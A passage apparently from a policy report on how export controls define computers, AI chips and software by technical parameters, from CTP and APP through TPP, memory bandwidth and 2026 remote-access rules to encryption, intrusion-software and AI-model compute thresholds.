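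Ordinary products drove the increases. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the controls for those fifty countries, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. Congress had made the problem worse with a 1997 law that required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the same countries. The law also made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before a higher figure could take effect.

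By the end, CTP also ranked computers in the wrong order, which raising the limit could not fix. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it greatly overrated systems built from mass-market processors compared with true supercomputers. Some calculations also required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts disagreed about the answer. The United States and Japan proposed a new formula in 2005, and Wassenaar's members accepted it unanimously.

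### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), took effect in the United States in April 2006 and is still in use. The exporter first calculates a rate R for each processor and then adds up the rates, each multiplied by a weight W:

R = clock frequency × 64-bit operations per cycle

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. The Bureau based the higher weight on the share of peak speed that vector machines achieved in the applications it cared about. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second.

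One of the Bureau's examples is a server with four ordinary processors that run at 2.6 billion cycles a second and perform two operations per cycle:

2.6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 0.3 × 4 = 6.24 × 10⁹, or 0.00624 WT

A Cray X1E supercomputer with 1,024 vector processors scored 16.6 weighted teraflops (WT), about 22 times the original limit of 0.75 WT.

The Bureau told exporters to add together processors connected by special high-performance networks, but not servers connected by standard networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand. A cluster of the servers above, connected by Ethernet, therefore scores 0.00624 WT however many servers it has. In a Cray XT3, which linked the same type of processor by a special network, 481 processors were enough to pass the limit. The distinction made sense for identifying machines that run one tightly connected simulation, but it works badly for AI because many of the largest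 training clusters use InfiniBand or Ethernet.

Wassenaar's members have since raised the limit in steps that included 3, 8 and 29 WT. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) puts it at 70 WT, 93 times the original. The limit is lower, at 24 WT, for software and technology used to develop or produce computers, presumably because one design can be used to build many machines.

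APP also ignores all arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, so a processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is. Weapons designers need that precision because a simulation of an explosion repeats its calculations so many times that small rounding errors can build up and spoil the result. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, and their developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer because the same area of silicon can then do far more operations a second.

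CTP had faults, but it would have partly counted this kind of arithmetic. APP's drafters stopped counting it so that the measure would focus on the supercomputers of their time, years before anyone trained large neural networks on specialised chips. The change improved the measure for one military use but made it much less sensitive to another, which they had no particular reason to expect.

### A separate measure for AI chips

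In October 2022 the Bureau introduced an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, with a measure that it later named Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The official formula doubles the number of combined multiply-and-add steps. Data sheets already count each of these steps as two operations, so using their figures gives the same result. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest score.

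Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rates its A100 chip of 2020 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the A100 is twice as fast, and the score is again 4,992. Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different precision. The limit was 4,800, just below the A100's score. Nvidia's data sheets also list doubled speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The rule excludes these speeds, but an exporter who used them by mistake would calculate a score of 9,984.

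The H20, a chip that Nvidia later designed for the Chinese market, reportedly performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200, which is sold worldwide, at 989.5 trillion operations a second and a TPP of 15,832. The table compares the three chips using Nvidia's ratings, except for the H20, whose ratings come from the trade press. The APP figures use the lower weight because these chips probably don't meet the list's definition of a vector processor.

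| | A100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | 312 | 148 | 989.5 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| TPP per mm² | 6.0 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| 64-bit operations (trillions per second) | 19.5 | 1 | 67 |
| APP (WT) | 5.9 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

By TPP, the H20 is almost half as powerful as the A100. By APP, it is about a twentieth as powerful, because Nvidia gave it very little capacity for 64-bit arithmetic. All three chips have an APP far below 70 WT, and a single H200 would reach only 60 WT even with the higher weight.

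But APP applies to whole computers, and AI servers typically hold eight of these chips. If officials treat the eight as sharing memory, a server of H200s scores about 161 WT and is on the list. A server of A100s scores 47 and a server of H20s scores 2.4, so neither is on the list. APP therefore covers an AI server only if its chips are also fast at 64-bit arithmetic.

### Redesigned chips and new parameters

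Under a second condition in the October 2022 entry, a chip was covered only if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100's rate was exactly 600. The technical reason for the condition was that the largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers have to split the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800 from its next chip, the H100, by cutting the link speed from 900 to 400. The H800 kept the H100's full speed at 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP was more than three times the limit. The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing link speed alone, which affected its customers less than reducing TPP would have.

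The Bureau's answer, in October 2023, was to remove the condition on transfer rate. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own. The Bureau also added a new parameter, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only silicon with advanced, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is covered if its density is at least 5.92, just under the A100's 6.04. Without this test, a maker could have split a large chip into smaller ones, each below 4,800, and sold the customer more of them. If Nvidia cut an A100 into three equal parts, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so all three would be covered. Four equal parts would each have a TPP of 1,248 and would not be covered. The floor of 1,600 therefore limits splitting but doesn't prevent it, and a lower floor would have covered many more ordinary chips.

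A second band in the entry covers somewhat weaker chips for data centres. It includes those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it falls just below the TPP threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second. Its silicon appears to be the same size as the H100's with most of the arithmetic units turned off, which keeps the density low but makes the chip expensive for its speed.

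The H20 was still attractive for running models, because TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read every weight in a typical model. For the 20-gigabyte model described earlier, the A100 could make at most 100 such passes a second and the H20 200:

2,000 GB/s ÷ 20 GB = 100 per second

4,000 GB/s ÷ 20 GB = 200 per second

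On this task, the H20 can be twice as fast as the A100 with less than half the TPP. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. The government started granting licences for the H20 that summer, but memory bandwidth remained in the rules.

A redesigned chip is sometimes evidence that a limit works. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, which noticeably slows the training of large models. If the purpose was to deny China fast training, the 2023 rule largely did so per chip sold, whereas the 2022 rule achieved little because the H800 gave up much less performance. The H20 shows a different failure, which is that the regulated number was a reasonably good measure of a chip's usefulness for training but a poor measure of its usefulness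 for running a finished model.

Like the earlier limit that covered the Power Mac, the TPP limit has covered a consumer product. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285, so the 2023 rule applied to it. Nvidia responded with a version for China that was about a tenth slower. The Bureau had anticipated some of this by treating chips more leniently if their makers had not "designed or marketed" them for data centres. When a gaming card and a data-centre chip have the same TPP, the rule therefore distinguishes them by what their makers intended and advertised them for.

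### The terms for H200-class chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of H200-class chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chips still need a licence, and the limits in entry 3A090 did not change. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now decide applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them.

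The rule names two products that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl puts the MI325X at a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second, so the Bureau seems to have chosen limits just large enough for it. The TPP limit of 21,000 describes what the two companies were selling when the government decided to allow the sales. It is not a level that weapon designers need in the way that a missile needs a certain range.

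Most of the conditions concern the sale rather than the chip:

- The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers.
- The chips may not be for military or intelligence users, and the buyer must check its own customers so that such users can't reach the chips remotely.
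- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and it may have no financial stake in the deal.

The cap on shipments deals with redesign better than any of the earlier parameters. A maker can change a chip's specifications fairly cheaply, but it can't easily create a large US market for a deliberately weakened chip. The cap is half of a chip's US sales, so it would be zero for a chip made only for China, and Nvidia could not use this route for another H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security also limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and asks exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications.

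The laboratory tests are possible because the rule uses parameters. An engineer can check a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and links against the application without knowing anything about the customer, but no laboratory could certify that a chip was unsuited to "advanced AI". The tests can't establish what the buyer will do with the chip, so the other conditions are still necessary.

### Remote access and the exemption for recommender systems

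A company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time on it in a foreign data centre. A further US rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

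Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, counted at one data centre or across several that operate as a unified whole. That equals about 758 H200s, which could train the ten-billion-weight model described earlier in about 56 hours at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

Adding up whole data centres corrects a weakness in APP, which counts a cluster on a standard network as if it were a single server. But the threshold still measures speed rather than the amount of computation, so a customer with half as many chips can complete the same training run in twice the time without reaching it. An operator might also keep its data centres separate enough not to count as linked. Morrison Foerster advise firms with several sites to consider whether to keep computing for the affected customers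 apart from the rest.

The rule then exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these "do not pose the same national security threat". This is a reasonable judgement about risk, since a system that predicts what people will buy is of little use to an army. But a modern recommender system is a neural network, and companies can train it on the same chips as a language model. Two customers could rent identical clusters with a combined TPP of 20,000,000, and whether each brought the data centre under the licence requirement would depend on what they were training.

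So the number determines when the rule starts to apply, but the purpose can still exempt a use. The exemption for thermal cameras in cars also depends on purpose, but that exemption includes a physical check, and rented chips have none. A customer could train a recommender one day and a model for planning cyber-attacks the next, and the chip's specifications would be the same. Enforcement therefore depends on the data centre's operator knowing what customers are running and reporting it honestly. The boundary between exempt and regulated uses may also be unclear, for instance if a retailer trains a general language model and uses it partly to recommend products.

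The rule covers later changes of use. If a data centre that was outside the control begins to supply the affected companies above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. This works only if someone notices the change.

The Bureau based its licence requirement on destination rather than use for five countries where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also removed a Biden-era framework that the government had never enforced, including its entry for model weights.

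Following the president's order on vocabulary, the Bureau replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout, writing "SI semiconductors" and "SI models". Exporters can mostly ignore these terms, because whether a chip needs a licence depends on its entry number and its TPP, which did not change.

### The European and British entries

The EU published its own update on the same day, 19 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) identifies it as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, in force from 20 November, and reports that it adds integrated circuits under entry 3A501. The Commission had adopted the text on 14 September as C(2026) 6323. According to Bollhalder's *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (2026), the regulation implements 2025 decisions by three of the export-control regimes and adds controls that go beyond the regimes.

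The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU's new items include advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, among them chips with "one or more digital processing units". The US entry 3A090 uses the same phrase before it sets limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The phrase alone would cover the controller in a washing machine, so any such entry needs numbers to be useful.

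The EU list already had a related entry, 4A507, which covers any computer that contains at least one chip of a type listed in paragraph 3A501.a.16. It sets no threshold for the computer as a whole, so nobody has to calculate what the processors can do together. The 70 WT entry for computers remains, so the EU applies APP to computers in general and also controls any computer that contains a listed chip. This is a sensible way to cover AI servers without rewriting the older measure.

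Some governments acted before the EU as a whole. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Global Sanctions, 2026) reports that Finland's national list covers high-performance chips such as graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Britain added a chip entry in 2024. Its first condition, according to *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, is a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more. The United States had dropped that condition in October 2023 because the A800 and H800, with links at 400 gigabytes a second, did not meet it. A government that copies another's parameter can also copy a loophole that chipmakers have already found.

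Britain has since moved its entries on emerging technologies into a "500 series" in line with the EU's (Global Sanctions, *UK amends export control regulations*, 2025). A further revision covering advanced computing was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 (official notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions, *Notice to Exporters 2026/24*, 2026).

### Were the numbers worth it?

The strongest argument for the numbers is that companies could follow them. Nvidia could design a chip with a TPP of 2,368 because it knew the limit was 2,400. Critics may see that as the rule's weakness, and a vaguer rule against chips "suited to advanced AI" might have made Nvidia more cautious. But it would also have made every maker of graphics cards more cautious, and officials would have had to argue about each product without a measurement to settle the question. The Bureau could also see exactly what the redesigned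 chips had kept, and it used that knowledge to choose the next parameter.

Each correction took time. A year passed between the first chip rule and the one that covered the H800, and Nvidia could sell that chip to Chinese customers for much of that period. Adding more parameters helps, but it makes the rules harder to follow. In 2022, a company needed two figures from a data sheet to apply the entry. A company that wants to send H200s to China now needs the TPP, the memory bandwidth, its American sales, a laboratory report and an account of its customer's customers.

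How much a limit's obsolescence matters depends on its purpose. The CTP and APP limits separated rare machines from common ones, so they had to rise as fast computers became common. The United States uses TPP to try to keep certain countries behind its own level, and it has left the basic limit at 4,800 since 2022. A fixed limit suits this purpose better than the earlier one, but more gaming cards and other ordinary products will exceed it each year. The government then has to raise the limit, exempt products by purpose, or process a growing number of licences for goods it isn't concerned about.

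Regulators can also write future increases into a rule. In January 2025 the Bureau told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a transistor count below 30 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that figure rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Scheduling the increases spares officials some of the rewriting that CTP required, but they have to guess the pace of progress in advance. A schedule for transistor counts also doesn't help if makers find another way to make chips faster.

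## Can software be controlled by what it does?

A program has no weight or range, and its speed depends mostly on the computer that runs it. Control lists therefore define most controlled software by its connection to listed hardware. On the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, for example, software specially designed to develop or produce a listed computer is also listed. When the concern is the program itself rather than a particular machine, the drafters have to describe what the program does, as they did for submersibles that choose their own course.

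Occasionally, a function can be measured by a number that is usable as a control limit. One telecommunications entry covers equipment that compresses speech to fewer than 700 bits a second, and software specially designed to give equipment that ability. An ordinary mobile call uses roughly 12,000 bits a second, so the entry doesn't cover ordinary phones, but an army may well want speech that fits through a very narrow or faint radio channel. Encryption can similarly be measured by key length.

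### Encryption and the length of the key

Encryption scrambles data with a secret number, called a key, so that only somebody who has the key can read it. Governments control its export because strong encryption in foreign hands makes their intelligence services' work harder. The most direct attack is to try every possible key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities. Wassenaar's main threshold is 56 bits, for ciphers that use the same key to scramble and unscramble. A computer that tested a billion keys a second would get through all the 56-bit keys in a little over two years:

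2⁵⁶ keys ÷ 10⁹ keys per second ≈ 7.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or 2.3 years

With 128-bit keys, the same computer would need about 10²² years.

Key length is hard to improve on as a technical parameter, because it is a whole number that any competent engineer can read from the product's documentation, and it directly affects how hard the encryption is to break. But the threshold still covered a huge range of ordinary products, because browsers, phones and banking apps routinely use keys of 128 bits or more.

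One problem is that the limit on key length is easy to exceed. Doubling a rocket's range takes years of engineering, but a programmer can lengthen a key by choosing a different standard cipher. The bigger problem is that a shop taking card payments needs an unguessable key as much as an army does. Raising the limit, as officials did for computers, would not have helped. A 128-bit key is already infeasible to guess, so no higher limit would separate an army's needs from a shop's. A general note makes the control broader still, because exporters have to check an encryption function against this part of the list even when it is only a component of another product.

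The drafters kept the number and added an exclusion based on how companies sell the product. According to a US government announcement reproduced by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2000), a digital-rights group, Wassenaar's members had removed encryption software from the general exemption for retail software and written a separate "Cryptography Note", which exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. They later dropped the 64-bit limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security then allowed mass-market treatment for products with longer keys for the first time.

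To qualify under the Wassenaar Arrangement's note, a product must be on sale to the public from stock, without restriction, over the counter, by post, online or by telephone. The buyer must be able to install it without much help but must not be able to easily change how it encrypts, and the seller must give the authorities technical details if they ask.

None of these conditions concerns the strength of the encryption. If two firms sold the same program, one through an app store and the other under individually negotiated contracts, only the second firm's product would be on the list. This distinction is sensible enough, because a licence requirement can't keep a program from a foreign army that can buy it online like anyone else. Although the entry specifies a key length, in many cases the way a product is sold determines whether it is controlled.

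### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added controls on commercial spyware. Learn Export Compliance, a training website for exporters, traces them to proposals by France and the United Kingdom. The targets included the products that Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) lists under their popular names, such as "state trojans" and "lawful malware". Spyware has no equivalent of key length, so the drafters defined "intrusion software" entirely by what it does. The text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the first US attempt to adopt the controls. A program has to meet both of these conditions:

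- Its maker specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as "sandboxing", which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer.
- It extracts or changes data, or it diverts a program from its normal course so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The notes exclude debuggers, which programmers use to find faults, as well as copy-protection software and tracking software that owners install to recover lost devices.

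The entries cover the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They do not control the intrusion software itself, as the law firm Akin Gump points out in a comparison of the rules. The drafters presumably wanted to protect victims of spyware, because if the spyware itself needed a licence, anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop would be exporting it without one. A government that buys spyware, however, needs a control console and a means of delivery, which are both on the list.

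This protected victims but not security researchers, who look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. To prove that a flaw matters, a researcher usually writes an exploit, a short program that takes advantage of it. A typical exploit gets past a protective countermeasure and makes the target run the researcher's instructions, so it meets both conditions. The researcher's notes on how to build it then count as technology for developing intrusion software, and e-mailing them to a software maker abroad is an export. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, have a similar problem because their commercial toolkits generate and deliver exploits. A tester may run the same code as a spy but has the permission of the computer's owner, which the definition doesn't mention.

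The Bureau of Industry and Security also read the entries this way. Its proposal of May 2015 stated that they included penetration-testing products and that the controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would by default have refused licences for products with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and they could have asked to see source code. The proposal also withheld the exemption for mass-market software. Officials would have looked favourably on applications to export to US companies' foreign subsidiaries and to certain allied governments, but the companies would still have had to apply.

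The Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research and received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts the complaints into three groups. Many commenters argued that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items the drafters had in mind. Many objected to the burden of licensing transactions that improve security. Many warned that the control on technology could cripple research. The US government decided it could not solve these problems by amending its own proposal and went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text.

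The members published three significant changes in December 2017:

- "Command and control" replaced the looser references to operating intrusion software and communicating with it, which brought the entries closer to tools for malicious use.
- A note freed technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- Another note freed software that only delivers updates, provided that it works with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator and that the result is not itself intrusion software or a tool for it.

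The UK government's list defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. A researcher may therefore send exploit notes to the software's maker without a licence, but the same notes are controlled if they go to a spyware company. The 2021 US rule extended the idea with a licence exception that covers most destinations. Exporters can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation. They also can't use it for many foreign government customers.

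These changes left the definition of intrusion software intact, which counts in its favour. The definition names no product, programming language or technique, so it can apply to spyware for a kind of phone that did not exist in 2013. It also brings some AI systems under control without mentioning AI. A model trained specifically to write exploits would probably count as software specially designed for the "generation" of intrusion software, but a general language model that writes them equally well probably would not. The drafters mistakenly treated a technical function as a sufficient sign of hostile use, and they took four years to correct this.

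A second entry from the same 2013 agreement covers systems for monitoring internet traffic on networks the size of a national backbone. To be covered, a system must analyse traffic at the level of individual applications, extract selected content and metadata such as messages and attachments, and index the results. It must also be specially designed both to search by personal identifiers, such as names or phone numbers, and to map the relationships of a person or group. A note excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality.

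Access Now, a digital-rights group, observed that the intrusion wording was broader than the monitoring wording. The Bureau of Industry and Security received far fewer comments on the monitoring entry, which suggests that its long list of conditions reassured companies with ordinary products. This is not conclusive, because many more people test software for flaws than build surveillance systems for whole countries. One obvious way to avoid the monitoring control is to sell the relationship map as a separate product. In 2015 the Bureau pointed out that its rules already forbid exporting equipment that the exporter intends somebody to combine into a listed system, but this helps only when officials can show that intent.

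### From "computer vision" to one kind of program

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorised the US Commerce Department to control "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) sought public comment on how to identify them. It listed fourteen broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight, and divided artificial intelligence into eleven parts. Most were branches of the field, including neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, natural language processing and planning. The examples included machine translation, teaching systems, scheduling and game playing.

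The Bureau presented these categories as places to look for specific technologies, asked for criteria to pick them out, and left fundamental research outside the exercise. It didn't propose to license exports of everything called "planning" software. The category names would have been useless as entries on a control list, because "planning" would cover both a chess app and an airline's timetable software. The name of a branch of AI is adequate for organising a search, as the Pentagon's definition of AI was for organising budgets, but not for deciding who needs a licence.

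Fourteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) applied the opposite method to a narrow area of computer vision. In *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), Hogan Lovells saw no direct link between this rule and the 2018 exercise, although the Bureau later described the rule as a control on an emerging technology under the same Act.

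The entry, 0D521, concerned software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite and aerial photographs, and "point clouds", which are collections of points with coordinates that together describe a surface. The software had to be specially designed for training a "deep convolutional neural network", a kind of neural network that passes small filters over an image in many successive layers, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. It also had to do all of the following:

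1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, in order to collect positive and negative samples (pictures that contain the object of interest and pictures that don't);
2. reduce the variation among the positive samples by adjusting them to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. train the network on both sets of samples to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find such objects in new imagery by matching their rotational pattern with that of the samples.

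Each condition excluded a group of products. A general machine-learning toolkit has no specific connection with maps or satellites, and its users mostly write code instead of clicking on pictures. Software that only runs a finished network does not train one, and a mapping program that lets people mark houses by hand has no network to train. An engineer who knew the product could have checked all four conditions in an afternoon.

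The entry was still somewhat too broad. Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, read it as covering some software for autonomous vehicles, which is plausible because the laser scanners on such vehicles produce point clouds. It had no threshold for accuracy or image resolution and no limit on the kind of object. A city's tool for counting swimming pools could have met every condition, as could an army's tool for finding missile launchers. Exporters of either needed a licence for every country except Canada, unless the export was for the US government's own purposes.

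The entry was also too narrow, because it covered the training software but probably not the trained weights, which have no graphical interface and train nothing. A company could have trained a network in the United States to recognise missile launchers and sent the weights to a foreign customer, and the entry would not obviously have stopped it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had placed the item in a temporary series that lasts one year, with up to two one-year extensions if the government has asked a multilateral regime to adopt the control. The United States sent Wassenaar a proposal within the first year. According to the Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the pandemic prevented the members from formally meeting in 2020 and left too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau extended the control a second time, until 6 January 2023.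 To extend it again, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security would have had to find that another extension was in the national interest, and the Bureau would have had to publish it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table that holds these temporary entries, shows no such extension. In June 2026 the table still included the geospatial software, with an expiry date of 6 January 2023 and no amendment since January 2022. It also still included an epoxy whose control had expired in 2016, so an item can remain in the table after its control ends. Without an extension, the geospatial entry lapsed and the software became "EAR99", the category for items that are subject to US export rules but not on the control list. Most exports of such items need no licence.

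Wassenaar doesn't seem to have adopted the control either. The members approved changes to their lists in December 2022, but the software part of the computer category in that edition contains no similar control. The pandemic explains the first two years of delay but not the third. It is unclear whether the other members disliked the wording, saw no need for the control or could not agree for political reasons, so the lapse is weak evidence that the control was badly drafted.

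### What happens to published code

The Wassenaar list exempts software "in the public domain" from every software entry, which here means software available without restrictions on passing it on. Its author may still hold the copyright, so ordinary open-source software qualifies. A parallel exemption covers technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. Unlike the general exemption for retail software, the public-domain exemption applies to encryption. US rules reach a similar result by placing "published" software and technology outside the export regulations altogether.

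The exemption depends on how widely the owner shares the code, not on what the code can do. In 2020 a company with a program that met all four geospatial conditions needed a licence to send it to one customer in France, but could have put the same program on a public website without a licence. The justification is mostly practical, since a licence requirement can't retrieve code that anyone can copy. Governments also don't want scientists to need a licence to publish a paper.

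Under the 2015 proposal and the exemption together, a security researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's software would have needed a licence to warn the company privately, but not to publish the details where criminals could read them. The note on vulnerability disclosure fixed this inconsistency.

The same exemption would matter a great deal for AI models, because many developers publish their weights. If the weights count as software or technology, publishing them exempts them from the list, whatever thresholds they exceed. A drafter who wanted to cover such models would have to override the exemption explicitly, and could then restrict only the first release. If the exemption stayed in place, a developer could avoid licensing by releasing the weights to everybody, and that is harder for a government to undo than any other form of export.

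### Conditions that are cheap to drop

If an entry covers only products that meet all four of its conditions, a supplier can avoid control by changing a product so that it fails any one of them. Most such changes would make a physical product much less useful. A thermal camera, for example, has to detect the right wavelengths to work. But a software supplier can often delete a feature, move it into a separate program or leave the customer to add it after the sale.

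A supplier could easily have escaped the geospatial entry in this way, and a military buyer would hardly have noticed the difference. The supplier could have removed the graphical interface and had the program read the positions of objects from a file that the customer made with another tool. It could have trained the network on views of each object from many angles, a standard method, instead of rotating the samples to a common angle. It could also have stopped using convolution. In October 2020, nine months after the entry took effect, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, a neural network that recognises images without relying on convolutional layers.

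Some conditions are much harder to escape. Spyware that every antivirus program detects is nearly useless to the people who buy spyware, so a supplier can't escape the definition of intrusion software by removing the ability to evade detection without losing those customers. Drafters could test each condition they consider by asking whether suppliers would lose customers by avoiding it. The graphical interface condition and the link speed condition in the first US chip rule would both have failed that test.

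The features hardest to remove from controlled software are often ones that legitimate users also need. Evading detection is essential to a spy, but also to a penetration tester checking whether a client's defences work. An entry based on such features will cover too much, but if the drafter narrows it with incidental features, suppliers can redesign their products in weeks to fall outside it. The 2017 text on intrusion software keeps the broad condition and exempts people by purpose and recipient. That is probably the better choice for software, but it loses much of the appeal of technical parameters because the exporter again has to judge the customer, as under a catch-all control.

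## Which laws and lists already define AI models by numbers?

Governments began defining AI models by numbers in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ figure has since appeared in two state laws, a US export control and a draft Chinese export control.

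The table compares those four texts with the EU's AI Act and a US directive of June 2026 that used no number. The last column gives a judgement on whether each text would still cover the right things without the term "AI" or any synonym for it.

| Text | Object | Number | Legal effect | Still needs "AI"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test, report and secure the model | Yes |
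| California SB 53 (2025) | Foundation models | More than 10²⁶ operations; over $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Public reports, incident reports, a safety framework | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier models | The same two figures | Similar duties from 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| US entry 4E091 (January 2025, rescinded November 2026) | Weights of closed AI models | More than 10²⁶ operations | Export licence | Yes |
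| China's draft, models | Large models | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten | Registration now, export licence later | Yes |
| China's draft, agents | AI agents | 20-step tasks, 60 agents at once or 200 tools, each with success rates | Registration now, export licence later | Yes |
| China's draft, clusters | Technology for AI computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator cards | Registration now, export licence later | Hardly |
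| US directive (June 2026) | Two named Anthropic models | None | Licence to provide them to any foreign person | No |

### Thresholds for safety duties

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company can't easily tell whether its own model has such capabilities, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The ten-billion-weight model described earlier took 6 × 10²² FLOP, so its developer would have to use about 167 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

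A developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the number of parameters (in practice, the weights), the model's results in standard tests, and whether the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An exporter of a rocket with a range of 400 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms has no comparable chance to argue that it doesn't belong on the control list.

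All of this applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines in words as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a rough numerical test of 10²³ FLOP of training compute, combined with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model above that number may still not qualify. For example, the guidelines don't count a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as general-purpose, because it performs only one narrow task.

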